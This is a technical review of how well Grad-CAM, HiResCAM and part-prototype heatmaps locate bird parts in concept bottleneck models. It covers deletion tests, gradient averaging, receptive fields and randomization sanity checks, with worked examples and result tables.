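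The form of the target may also explain the large regions. The target map applies a softmax to cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1, so a position with a similarity of 0.9 gets only about 1.5 times the weight of one with 0.5. The loss therefore encourages a broad, fairly flat heatmap over all the positions that remain in the target, which leads to a large region at half the maximum.

Apart from the loss, another difference is that LCBM trains the whole network, while the other models train only linear layers on top of an already trained one. In their ablation on the birds, Jeon and colleagues varied the patch size and the number of prototypes kept, and Inclusion stayed between 69.0% and 72.4%. Isolating the effect of the loss would require training the whole network in the same way without it.

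### Blacking out the part

Jeon and colleagues also ran a deletion test, which doesn't involve heatmaps. They set all pixels in a part's annotated box to zero, ran the model again and compared the concept score, as a probability, with the original. On the birds, the scores kept on average 79% of their value in LCBM, 87% in LfCBM and 90% in VLG-CBM. LCBM's scores also fell the most on the other three datasets.

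The fall in LCBM's score when the part is covered is Saralajew and colleagues' best answer to the objection that the model was trained for the heatmap test, because nothing in the training rewards such a fall. The fall is still modest. If "black wing" had a probability of 85%, keeping 79% of it would leave 67%, so the model would still predict a black wing on a bird whose wing is under a black rectangle. The rectangle may even supply some of the missing evidence for a concept that includes "black". Saralajew and colleagues interpret the 87–90% that older models keep as a sign that those models' concept predictions are insensitive to the part.

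Probabilities near 100% change little even when the logit falls a lot, which could have made one model look less sensitive than another. The published figures suggest that this did not determine the ranking on the birds. Dividing the average fall by the share of the score lost gives an original probability of about 85% for LCBM, 86% for LfCBM and 90% for VLG-CBM. A more serious problem is that the test had no control in which a black box of the same size covered another part of the bird, so LCBM may simply be more sensitive to black boxes in general.

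Inclusion and deletion sometimes rank the models differently, so a higher Inclusion score did not reliably mean that a model depended more on the annotated region. For skin disease, LfCBM's region contains the lesion point slightly more often than LCBM's (86.6% compared with 84.6%), but removing the lesion leaves LfCBM's scores at 81% of their original value, compared with 66% for LCBM. For cars, LfCBM passes the Inclusion test almost twice as often as VLG-CBM, but removing the part lowers its concept scores by 3.7 percentage points, compared with 7.3 for VLG-CBM.

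### Attribute maps inside the model

Earlier work on zero-shot learning, where a network must recognize species it never saw in training using only a list of their attributes, had already compared built-in maps with CAM. *Attribute Prototype Network for Zero-Shot Learning* adds a prototype for each attribute to such a network. For example, the network multiplies the prototype for "black wing" with the features at each position to produce a similarity map, and takes the map's highest value as the attribute score. The score therefore comes from the exact position where the map peaks, unlike in the averaged maps of Huang and colleagues.

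The training uses one list of attributes per species and no part locations. One loss makes the attribute scores match the list. A decorrelation loss encourages attributes of the same part to share features and attributes of different parts to use different ones, so that the network does not use a blue crown to predict a blue back. A compactness loss keeps the high values in each map close to its peak.

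To score a map, the researchers slide a box the size of the annotated part box over it and keep the position with the most heat. The part counts as found if the two boxes overlap enough. For each kind of attribute, such as breast colour, they use the map for the value the network scored highest. The baseline is a network without prototypes, trained only to predict the species, with CAM heatmaps for its attributes. *Attribute Prototype Network for Any-Shot Learning* (Xu, Xian and colleagues, 2022) extends the model by using the attribute maps to choose a crop of the photograph for a second pass. The table gives the percentage of parts found.

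| Model | Breast | Belly | Back | Head | Wing | Leg | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with CAM | 40.3 | 40.0 | 27.2 | 24.2 | 36.0 | 16.5 | 30.7 |
| Prototypes, attribute loss only | 41.6 | 43.6 | 25.2 | 38.8 | 31.6 | 30.2 | 35.2 |
| With decorrelation | 60.4 | 52.7 | 25.9 | 60.2 | 52.1 | 42.4 | 49.0 |
| With decorrelation and compactness | 63.1 | 54.6 | 30.5 | 64.1 | 55.9 | 50.5 | 52.8 |
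| With the second pass | 67.8 | 55.9 | 29.4 | 68.7 | 49.2 | 49.1 | 53.4 |

Prototypes, which replace pooling with a maximum, add only 4.5 points to the mean on their own. The decorrelation loss, which discourages the network from using one part as evidence for another, adds another 13.8. The baseline tends to mark the middle of the bird, which helps explain why it finds the breast and belly more often than the head and legs. In one photograph, its heatmap for "black wing" lies on the head. The prototype network also makes such mistakes, and it confuses white bellies with white breasts in some photographs. A detector trained on part annotations found 73.6% of the parts.

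The size of the boxes strongly affects these results. For a comparison with another model, Xu and colleagues lengthened the sides of the part boxes from a quarter to about 0.71 of those of the bird's box, so that each part box had half the area of the bird's box. This raised the mean for their full model from 53.4% to 79.9%, with no change to the model.

As in the comparison by Huang and colleagues, the two models differ in both map type and training. Neither is a standard concept bottleneck model. The CAM baseline never learned to predict individual attributes, and the prototype network predicts the species from pooled features, not from the attribute scores its prototype maps produce. The maps affect the species prediction only through the shared training and, in the later version, the choice of crop. A correct map for "black wing" therefore shows where the network found the attribute,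 but not that the species prediction used the wing.

Xu and colleagues asked people to judge the maps for photographs of animals and scenes, which had no part annotations. In each of two experiments, five students saw 50 pairs of maps and from each pair chose the map that covered the attribute more accurately. They preferred the prototype map to the CAM heatmap in 76.0% of cases and to the Grad-CAM heatmap in 74.4%. In another task, students saw three maps for the same attribute and chose which of two similar attributes the maps showed. They were right in 89.0% of cases with prototype maps, 60.0% with Grad-CAM and 55.0% with CAM, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

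The similar results for CAM and Grad-CAM are expected, since the two methods give nearly the same heatmap for such a network. The study was small, with 20 examples per method in the second task. It also measured whether the maps look right to people, which is again a test of localization.

### Teaching the model where the parts are

Ramachandram uses part annotations directly, in a model that does not need Grad-CAM. A pretrained vision transformer with fixed weights, DINOv3, divides the photograph into 32 × 32 patches. The model has one query for each of 12 bird parts. Each of the 293 attributes that describe a part depends only on that part's query, so all wing attributes, for example, share one attention map. The other 19 attributes, which describe size and shape, use a separate query for the whole bird.

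For part $p$ and patch $n$, the attention weight is

$$a_{p,n}=\operatorname{softmax}_n\!\left(\frac{Q_p^{\top}K_n}{\sqrt{d}}+\log(g_n+\varepsilon)-\frac{\lVert\Phi_n-\mu_p\rVert^2}{2\sigma_p^2}\right)$$

The first term measures how well the patch's key vector $K_n$ matches the part's query $Q_p$, where $d$ is the length of these vectors. In the second term, $g_n$ estimates whether the patch lies on the bird, and the tiny constant $\varepsilon$ avoids taking the logarithm of 0. The third term favours patches near the part's usual position $\mu_p$, where $\Phi_n$ is the patch's position and $\sigma_p$ controls how quickly the preference fades with distance. Ramachandram first sets $\mu_p$ to the part's average position in the annotated training photographs, and the model then adjusts it during training.

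The part supervision comes from an alignment loss, which pulls the centre of the attention map, $\sum_n a_{p,n}\Phi_n$, towards the part point in each annotated photograph. To see how many annotations this requires, Ramachandram varied the number of photographs with part points and measured how often the patch with the highest attention lay within one patch of the part point. The table gives averages over three training runs.

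| Training photographs with part points | Peak within one patch of the part | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no alignment loss) | 8.0% | 86.4% |
| 27 | 52.8% | 88.5% |
| 54 | 60.1% | 88.7% |
| 269 | 65.6% | 88.8% |
| 539 | 67.0% | 88.8% |
| 5,394 (all) | 70.4% | 88.9% |

At most nine of the 1,024 patches count as a hit, so a random patch would succeed less than 1% of the time. If the bird fills a quarter of the photograph, a random patch on the bird would still succeed only about 3.5% of the time. This makes 70.4% a far stronger result than a similar score with a 90 × 90 pixel box. The failure without alignment is striking because that model could already use only the wing query to predict wing attributes, yet this restriction did not make the query focus on the wing.

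Training with part annotations on 27 photographs, 0.5% of the training set, gives three quarters of the full result. Once there are some part points, adding more barely changes species accuracy. Without any, accuracy in the table is 86.4%, about 2.5 points below the fully supervised baseline's 88.95%, although Ramachandram writes in the abstract that it stays within a point of that baseline.

These scores measure how well the model finds parts on new photographs after training on the same kind of annotation. They do not show what a bottleneck model does when trained without part locations. The targets are also flawed because Ramachandram averages the left and right points for wings, legs and eyes, so a peak on either wing can count as a miss.

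A model's attention map can be centred on the right part even when the model predicts the wrong concept. In one photograph of a Tennessee warbler, the maps for the back, nape and beak are centred on those parts, but the model predicts a wrong colour for each with a probability of at least 97%.

In a comparison of two training methods, the model that found the named parts more often had concept scores that matched their names less closely. Ramachandram trained one version jointly on concepts and species, and another in sequence, so that the species loss could not change the concept scores. The joint version found the parts more often (70.8% compared with 64.2%) and was more accurate on species (89.0% compared with 77.1%). But the average mutual information between a concept and the species was also about twice as high in its scores. When Ramachandram corrupted half of the concepts at random,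 the sequential version lost nearly all its accuracy and the joint version almost none. He attributes this to the exact values of the joint model's concept scores, which contain species information that the yes-or-no labels don't express.

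## When the heatmap marks regions the model did not use

In some networks, a Grad-CAM heatmap is hot at positions that had no effect on the output, because Grad-CAM averages the gradients. "Black wing" can therefore pass a test of whether the heatmap contains the wing, even if nothing at the wing's position entered the score.

### One weight for a whole feature map

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, the average of its gradients, and applies it at every position. But the layers after the last convolution may treat positions differently. A fully connected final layer has a separate weight for every position of every feature map, so it can use a pattern on the left of the image and ignore the same pattern on the right. Grad-CAM's averaged weight is the same on both sides, so the heatmap can mark the pattern on the right even though the model ignored it.

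If we replace the pooling and the linear layer in the worked example with one dense layer, the same two feature maps can still give the same heatmap. Suppose the dense layer's weights in the left two columns of the grid are 2 for the first feature map and 0.5 for the second, and all its weights in the right two columns are 0. The gradients of a dense layer's output are its weights, so their averages over the 16 positions are 1 and 0.25, as before. Grad-CAM therefore produces the same heatmap, with 4 at the crow's head and 3.5 at the wing point, and "black wing" passes the test at half the maximum.

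But the wing point is in the third column, where every gradient is 0, so the feature values there could double or drop to 0 without changing the score. The two columns that the dense layer does not use contain 7.5 of the 14 units of heat. If the first feature map had the value 6 at the wing point instead of 3, the heatmap would peak there at 6.5. The concept would then pass even the strictest tests of the peak, with no change in its score.

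HiResCAM, the alternative from Draelos and Carin, uses the gradient at each position instead of the average:

$$H_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

For the dense layer in the example, this gives

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}0&8&0&0\\0&4.5&0&0\\0&0.5&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The head gets $2\times 4=8$ and the wing point gets 0, so the wing fails at every threshold above 0. The values add up to 13, which the dense layer adds to the bias. With a bias of −11, the logit is 2 and the probability of "black wing" is about 88%, as in the original example.

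Averaging can also hide a region that mattered. Suppose the weights for the first feature map are 2 in the left two columns and −2 in the right two. Their average is 0, so the first feature map contributes nothing to the Grad-CAM heatmap. The head gets no heat, even though it adds 8 to the logit. The wing point gets 0.5 from the second feature map, which is half of the new maximum of 1. It therefore still passes at a threshold of 0.5, although its position now lowers the logit by 6.

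### Where HiResCAM is exact

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for the last convolutional layer of any network that ends in one dense layer. The dense layer computes the logit by multiplying each feature value by a weight, then adding up the products and the bias. Before the ReLU, HiResCAM shows the sum of these products at each position, so a positive value means the features there raised the logit. Neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has this guarantee for networks with several dense layers.

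To measure how far Grad-CAM departs from the calculation in practice, they built versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one dense layer without pooling, and trained them to recognize 20 kinds of object in photographs. They then measured the distance between each heatmap and the products that make up the score. For Grad-CAM, the mean distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the class and the network. Birds had the second-highest distance in both networks, after airplanes. HiResCAM's distance was always 0 by definition, because its heatmap consists of those products. The distances have no natural scale, so they confirm that Grad-CAM is inexact without showing how often it highlights the wrong part of an object.

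A comparison by crowd workers is more informative for the inclusion test. The workers saw a Grad-CAM heatmap and a HiResCAM heatmap from the ResNet for each of 250 combinations of image and class. For birds, they judged Grad-CAM's hot area larger in 57% of answers and HiResCAM's larger in 29%. Grad-CAM's tendency to spread the heat would therefore raise Inclusion even if the model used only a small area.

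The spread also helped Grad-CAM match the outlines of whole objects. With the best threshold for each method and class, its mean IoU with the objects was 31.8% in the ResNet, compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM. The less faithful method localized objects better overall, although HiResCAM was ahead by 1.5 points for birds. Draelos and Carin argue that IoU should therefore never be used to measure how correct an explanation method is.

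They also give examples from a network that finds abnormalities in chest CT scans. For two lung findings, Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM marked the lungs. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM heatmap might conclude that the network used the wrong organ. Some later work has switched methods for this reason. *On Thin Ice* (2025) explains an animal detector for aerial photographs using HiResCAM and LayerCAM, which keeps only the positive gradients at each position. The animals are often small or partly hidden, so a heatmap that spreads too far is of little use.

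### Networks that ignore part of the image

One can test a heatmap method on a network that provably ignores a known region. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, did this first in theory and then with a trained network.

Their theorem covers a small network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU, max pooling (which keeps the highest value in each small block) and one dense layer. The dense layer's weights for the lower half of the grid are fixed at 0, so that half cannot affect the output. All other weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0, as in a network before training. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive at every position where the image patch is not completely black, including positions in the lower half. The lower bound on this value grows with the brightness of the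 patch.

The random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so before the ReLU the weighted sum at a given position is above 0 about half the time. The ReLU sets the negative sums to 0, which leaves a positive average. The theorem shows that nothing in Grad-CAM's formula keeps heat out of a region that the output ignores. However, it describes an untrained network, and it doesn't imply that every such network has heat in its ignored half.

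Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified VGG-16, a network that ends in three dense layers. They removed the last pooling step, which left a final grid of 14 × 14 positions, and fixed the first dense layer's weights for the bottom nine rows at 0. Pixels low in the image can still affect the upper rows of the grid, because each feature value depends on more of the image than its own square. Only the bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, have no influence on the output. Trained on ImageNet with this blind zone, the network named the right class for 66.5% of the validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the blind zone.

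They then made two sets of 100 images, with one image per set for each of 100 kinds of animal. In the first set, the top 170 rows come from one photograph and the bottom 54 from another of the same kind of animal. For the second, an image generator drew one animal above another of its kind, and the researchers cropped each picture so that the lower animal lay mostly in the blind zone. A good heatmap should mark only the upper animal.

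For each heatmap, they divided the norm (the square root of the sum of the squared values) of the blind zone by the norm of the whole heatmap. The table gives the average ratio as a percentage.

| Method | Two photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use gradients. Score-CAM weights each feature map by the network's score when the map masks the image, and Ablation-CAM weights it by how much the score drops when the map is removed. Both mark the blind zone about as much as Grad-CAM does, which suggests that the problem is using a single weight for each feature map, however that weight is computed.

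An uninformative heatmap, with the same value everywhere, would score about 49%, the square root of 24%, because these shares are not shares of heat. Grad-CAM's 22.7% is well below that. But the correct score is 0, and the lower animal received heat in many of the pictures. An annotated point on that animal could therefore pass the inclusion test even though none of the pixels around it had any effect.

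HiResCAM avoids this because the gradients at the masked positions are exactly 0. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also report a drawback. The masked rows of the grid cover more of the image than the blind zone does, and HiResCAM's enlarged heatmap is blank over the bottom 61% of the image. This blank area includes a band above the blind zone, covering 37% of the image, where the pixels can influence the score. HiResCAM correctly shows which positions of the last feature maps count, but not necessarily which pixels do, so a bird's wing in this band would fail the test even if the network had used it.

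Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, designed a similar test with four images in a 2 × 2 grid. They pass each image through the convolutional layers separately and give each its own final layers, so the score for one image cannot depend on the other three. The images at the top left and bottom right show the same class. In one example, both show butterflies, and the Grad-CAM heatmap for the top-left image's score also marks the butterfly at the bottom right. The second butterfly activates the same feature maps as the first, and Grad-CAM applies the same weights to both.

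The same could happen in the bird photographs. If a network used the black feathers of the crow's head but ignored those of the wing, and one feature map responded to both, Grad-CAM would mark the wing because it resembles the head. But this requires final layers that treat the two positions differently, which many bottleneck models do not have.

### Why average pooling removes the problem

With global average pooling and one linear layer, the gradient is $w_k/Z$ at every position, so averaging the gradients loses nothing. The same holds whatever layers follow the pooling. Write $m_k$ for the mean of feature map $k$ and $F$ for everything that happens after the pooling, so that $y=F(m_1,\dots,m_K)$. By the chain rule, the gradient is

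$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial m_k}\cdot\frac{\partial m_k}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=\frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial m_k}$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $i$ or $j$, so the gradient is the same at every position. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM then multiply the same feature values by the same numbers and give identical heatmaps at the last convolutional layer.

When $F$ is a linear layer, each method's values add up to the output, apart from the bias. If $F$ contains nonlinear steps, for example because a species score depends on concept probabilities that have passed through a sigmoid, the two methods still agree, but their values no longer add up to the output. The heatmap then describes the effect of small changes, which can differ from the effect of removing a feature. Eshghi and colleagues likewise warn that gradients measure local sensitivity and not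 necessarily causal contribution.

The pooling has to be an average over the whole grid. Suppose that the network took the maximum of each feature map instead and gave the two maxima weights of 16 and 4. Only the position of each maximum then has a nonzero gradient: 16 at the head for the first feature map, and 4 in row 3, column 3 for the second. Divided by 16 positions, these again give averages of 1 and 0.25. Three different networks thus have the same Grad-CAM heatmap:

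| Final layers | Head's contribution to the logit | Wing point's contribution | Grad-CAM at the wing point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, then a linear layer | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Dense layer that ignores the right half | 8 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Max pooling, then a linear layer | 64 | 0 | 3.5 |

The wing passes at half the maximum in all three, but it contributed to the score in only one.

Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets among the networks that end in average pooling and one linear layer. The models that Jeon and colleagues tested pool the feature maps of a ResNet-50, so gradient averaging cannot explain a pass or a failure for them. Huang and colleagues' older models have the same layout when built on ResNets and DenseNets, but they made those heatmaps with Grad-CAM++, which sets negative gradients to 0. With average pooling, a feature map with a negative weight then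 drops out completely. The heatmap shows only the features that count in favour of "black wing", so a region can be hot even if its features count against "black wing" on balance. Huang and colleagues' own model takes the maximum of each similarity map, so Grad-CAM heatmaps made from those maps would have the fault in the table's last row.

The derivation also holds only for the last convolutional layer. An earlier layer has more convolutions and ReLUs between it and the pooling, so its gradient can vary with position. The heatmaps that Kondapaneni and colleagues took from every convolutional layer may therefore contain heat in places that had no effect. The derivation does not cover transformers that, instead of averaging the patches, predict from a separate class token, a vector that gathers information from the patches.

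An analyst unsure about a network can compute both heatmaps from the same backward pass. If they are identical for an image, the averaging made no difference for that image. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026), which explains classifiers of malicious programs converted into images, found negligible differences between the two and kept Grad-CAM for its measurements. The paper predicts larger differences at intermediate layers. In the polyp study by Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco, by contrast, the two methods' peaks missed the polyp at very different rates, so the gradients in that network must have varied with position.

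Papers often omit this check. In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network to recognize diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd. They conclude from Grad-CAM heatmaps that its predictions rest on the diseased areas of the leaves and not on the background. The network's final layers use two pooling operations. If one of them is max pooling, the heatmaps may highlight some regions that had no effect on the predictions.

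### What randomization checks rule out

Defenders of Grad-CAM often cite a different kind of evidence. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, can produce a convincing outline of a bird without using any network. A heatmap method that did much the same would be useless for finding out why a network gave its answer.

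"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposes two checks. The first replaces a network's learned weights with random ones to see whether the heatmap changes. The paper applies this check to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, randomizing its layers in 17 steps from the output down to the first layers, and also one layer at a time. The second shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorized more than 95% of them. Since the shuffled labels have nothing to do with the images, a heatmap that explains what the network learned should differ from that of a normally trained network. The paper runs this check on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

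Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed both checks. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM heatmap by a guided backpropagation heatmap. The heatmaps from these two failing methods hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random.

Grad-CAM passed less clearly on the structural similarity index (SSIM), which scores how well the local patterns of two images match. When Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM to compare heatmaps for Inception v3, Grad-CAM's heatmaps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. Grad-CAM's heatmaps are coarse and smooth, so they may score as similar even when their hot spots have moved.

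Passing the checks shows that the heatmap depends on the network's weights and training labels, but not that the network used the hot regions. In the worked example, if the dense layer's weights in the left two columns change from 2 and 0.5 to −1 and 3, the Grad-CAM averages become −0.5 and 1.5. The heatmap's peak then moves from the head to row 3, column 3. This shows that the heatmap depends on the weights, as the check requires, but the new peak is in a column that the layer still ignores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient. A network can also be trained to produce misleading heatmaps.

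Later critics doubt that the checks can rank the methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that random noise would get an almost perfect result, because two noise images are barely similar. A method can therefore improve its result by being noisier. They also blurred the regions that each method ranked highest and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients on this test, the reverse of their order in the randomization check.

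Binder and colleagues also show that a faithful heatmap should not change completely when the model's last layers are reset to random weights. The earlier layers stay intact, so parts of the image that produced no response there before still produce none. Strong responses also tend to stay influential under random weights. For two equally large groups of feature values, one at least ten times as strong as the other, their formula gives only about a 3% chance that the weaker group contributes more to a neuron than the stronger one, when the stronger group's contribution is positive. They accept the checks as a yes-or-no test of whether randomization has any effect, but not as a score for comparing methods.

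Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute some failed sanity checks to the images. If a photograph contains a single object on a plain background, a trained and an untrained network may both respond to that object, so we learn little about the method from similar heatmaps. They built tasks in which the right region was known and differed from the most conspicuous one. In one task, each image combined two photographs, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original check, gave clearly different heatmaps for trained and untrained networks and marked the right photograph. Yona and Greenfeld did not test Grad-CAM, but their point applies to CUB, where nearly every photograph has one bird as its main subject.

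As a control for the part test, an analyst could keep the trained convolutional layers, replace only the concept layer with random weights, and run the inclusion test again. The feature maps would still respond mainly to the bird, so some of the new heatmaps would contain the wing point. If "black wing" passed in 60% of the photographs with the trained concept layer and in 50% with random weights, most of its passes would be due to where the feature maps are active, and few to what the model had learned about black wings.

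## Whether a place in the feature map is the same place in the image

Enlarging a heatmap to the size of the photograph assumes that the value at each grid position comes from the square of pixels beneath it. Huang and colleagues say that locating concepts requires this, but that deep networks do not guarantee it. If a position over the crow's wing also depends on pixels of the head, some of the heat on the wing may come from the head, and "black wing" can then pass the inclusion test because of the head.

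### How much of the image one position can depend on

The receptive field of a grid position is the area of the image whose pixels can influence its value. In the first convolutional layer, it is as large as the filter. Every later filter combines neighbouring positions and so widens the field. If a layer has filters of width $k$, and the positions it reads are $d$ pixels apart in the image, the width $r$ of the field grows to

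$$r_{\text{new}}=r_{\text{old}}+(k-1)\,d$$

Each time the network halves its grid, $d$ doubles, so later layers widen the field faster. Filters of width 1 don't widen it at all. The table applies the formula to a common version of ResNet-50 and a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels.

| After | Grid | Distance between positions | Width of the receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter and pooling | 56 × 56 | 4 pixels | 11 pixels |
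| Stage 1 (three 3 × 3 filters) | 56 × 56 | 4 pixels | 35 pixels |
| Stage 2 (four) | 28 × 28 | 8 pixels | 91 pixels |
| Stage 3 (six) | 14 × 14 | 16 pixels | 267 pixels |
| Stage 4 (three) | 7 × 7 | 32 pixels | 427 pixels |

The receptive field of each position in the final feature map is almost twice as wide as the photograph, but the enlarged heatmap shows that position as a square 32 pixels wide. Saralajew and colleagues also note that commonly used ResNets have receptive fields covering most or all of the image.

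The receptive field limits which pixels can affect a value in the feature map, and those near its centre usually affect it most. With two stacked filters of width 3 along a single row, a value in the second layer depends on five inputs, which reach it by 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths. If the weights are equal, the middle input has three times the influence of an outermost one. The effective receptive field, the area that matters in practice, is therefore often much smaller than the full one. But training sets the weights, so a network can still learn to use pixels far from the centre if they help.

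### Heat on the wing that comes from the head

This problem is separate from gradient averaging. In a network with average pooling and one linear layer, the heatmap adds up to the score exactly, but the sum is over feature values, not pixels. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) point out in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* that Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer explains only the final layers of the network and treats all the convolutional layers as preprocessing.

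In the worked example, the wing point's position has the value 3 in the first feature map and contributes 3.5 to the logit. Suppose a 3 × 3 filter computed this 3 by adding 1 from features at the wing and 2 from features at the head, which is diagonally next to it. Then 2 of the 3.5 units of heat on the wing come from the head. Suppose also that the value of 4 at the head's own position depends only on the head, and that no positions besides these two depend on the head. Removing the head would then lower the logit by 6, from 2 to −4, and the probability of "black wing" from 88% to about 2%. The heatmap shows only 4 units at the head's position. HiResCAM gives the same heatmap because it also starts from the feature values.

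### Evidence from part-prototype networks

Much of the evidence on misalignment comes from part-prototype networks, which predict the class from prototypes like those in the concept model of Huang and colleagues. The best known is ProtoPNet, which has several prototypes for each species. To show where a prototype matched, software enlarges the similarity map and draws a box around its highest values. This doesn't use gradients, but like Grad-CAM, it assumes that a place in the feature map is the same place in the image.

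Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested the assumption directly. For each test photograph in CUB, they took the prototype with the highest similarity and drew a box around the hottest 10% of its enlarged map. They then changed only the pixels outside the box to lower the similarity as much as possible. In one example, the similarity fell by 75%, which could not have happened if it depended only on pixels inside the box. They also measured how far the box moved and how many prototypes of other species overtook the original one.

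Such a search shows that outside pixels can influence a match, but not how much they contributed in the unaltered photograph, where their contribution could be far less. To reduce this influence, Sacha and colleagues pass each training image through the network a second time with everything outside the hot region masked, and penalize any difference between the two similarity maps.

Huang and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment as a reason to doubt the alignment. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues added noise to bird photographs to move a prototype's best match, for example from the head to the stomach. The noise changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for people to notice. They tested the five strongest prototypes in each of 200 correctly classified photographs, and counted a photograph as a success if the match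 moved for at least one of the five.

| Network | Training | Photographs in which a match moved | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 99.5% | 75.8% |
| ResNet-18 | With adversarial noise | 34.0% | 56.3% |
| ResNet-34 | Standard | 93.0% | 79.6% |
| ResNet-34 | With adversarial noise | 27.0% | 58.8% |

However, Hoffmann and colleagues added the noise only to the patches whose similarities they wanted to change. The experiment therefore shows that the features of a stomach can resemble those of a head while the stomach still looks like a stomach. It is weak evidence that a position in the feature map depends on distant pixels, which the test by Sacha and colleagues measures.

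Their other experiment tested cues that have no single location. They trained networks on CUB with the photographs of half the species heavily compressed. The networks named 80–82% of the test birds correctly when the test photographs were compressed in the same way, but only 45–50% when none were compressed. Compression leaves faint artefacts all over a picture, and the similarity maps did not show that the networks relied on them. A hot region on the wing could likewise reflect compression artefacts rather than the colour of the feathers.

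Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) proposed two scores to test such doubts in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*. They draw a box of fixed size around each prototype's peak and list the part points inside it. The consistency score is the share of prototypes whose box contains the same part in at least a set proportion of a species' photographs. The stability score is the share of photographs in which the list of parts stays the same after noise is added. They conclude that existing part-prototype networks are not sufficiently interpretable.

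Both scores can reveal that a location is unreliable, but they can't confirm that it is correct. If the features over the wing always encoded information from the head, the peak could stay on the wing in every photograph, with or without noise, and the network would get perfect scores on both.

Huang, Xue and colleagues argue that deep layers lose spatial information that shallow layers retain, so they align the last layer with a shallow one during training. The later concept model of Huang, Song and colleagues does the same. Saralajew and colleagues object that such training encourages features to be local but does not guarantee it, because the receptive field stays as large as before.

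### Grids of photographs and the choice of layer

Rao and colleagues built images in which they knew roughly where the heat should fall. They arranged four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid, each of a different class that the network recognized with at least 99% confidence, and made a heatmap for one of the classes. The score is the share of the heat that falls on the photograph of that class, so a uniform heatmap gets 25%. Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer localized well on this test.

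In this version, all four photographs can influence the score. One grid had two breeds of dog in opposite corners, and features of one dog raised the score for the other, so heat on the "wrong" dog may be faithful. The version with the two butterflies removes this ambiguity by disconnecting the photographs from one another. Grad-CAM did worse there, while methods that keep a separate gradient for each position were almost perfect. The little heat they misplaced came from enlarging the heatmap, which spreads heat across the borders between photographs.

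A third version isolates the effect of receptive fields. The network processes the whole grid at once, but the final layers for each photograph read only the positions above it. A neighbouring photograph can therefore affect the score only through receptive fields that cross the border. Most results were very similar to those with the connections fully cut. For gradient-based methods, however, the share of heat on the correct photograph fell as Rao and colleagues traced the score further back towards the pixels. They attribute this drop to the overlapping fields.

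Some evidence does cross the borders between photographs, but apparently not enough to change the scores much. This is more reassuring about whole objects than about their parts, because each photograph in the grid is 224 pixels wide and a bird's head and wing may be only a few dozen pixels apart. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot judge where the heat falls within the correct photograph.

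A heatmap from an earlier layer ties each position to a smaller area of the image, but it may localize parts less well. After the second stage of ResNet-50, a position can depend on 91 pixels in each direction instead of 427. Early layers respond to edges and textures that many parts share, and averaging gradients there can harm the heatmap even in a ResNet. Rao and colleagues tested seven convolutional networks and found that Grad-CAM localized poorly except near the final layer. When they applied it at the input of VGG19, it marked edges in all four photographs, and its median score was below the 25% that a uniform heatmap would get.

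They had more success with Integrated Gradients, traced back to the pixels and then blurred. On VGG19, a blur 257 pixels wide gave better localization than Grad-CAM at the last layer. The blur also raised the rank correlation between the two methods' scores from 0.3 to 0.78, so they agreed more on which grids were easy and which were hard. Places in this network's last layer therefore seem to match places in the image at a coarse scale. Because the blur is wider than a whole photograph in the grid, these results cannot show whether they also match at the scale of a wing.

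### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses rendered images of 50 artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, and its software can render any bird again without a chosen part, leaving no hole in the picture. Half of the training images could have parts missing, so a bird without wings is not unusual input for the network. This avoids a weakness of deletion tests on photographs, where a black rectangle is itself an unfamiliar feature.

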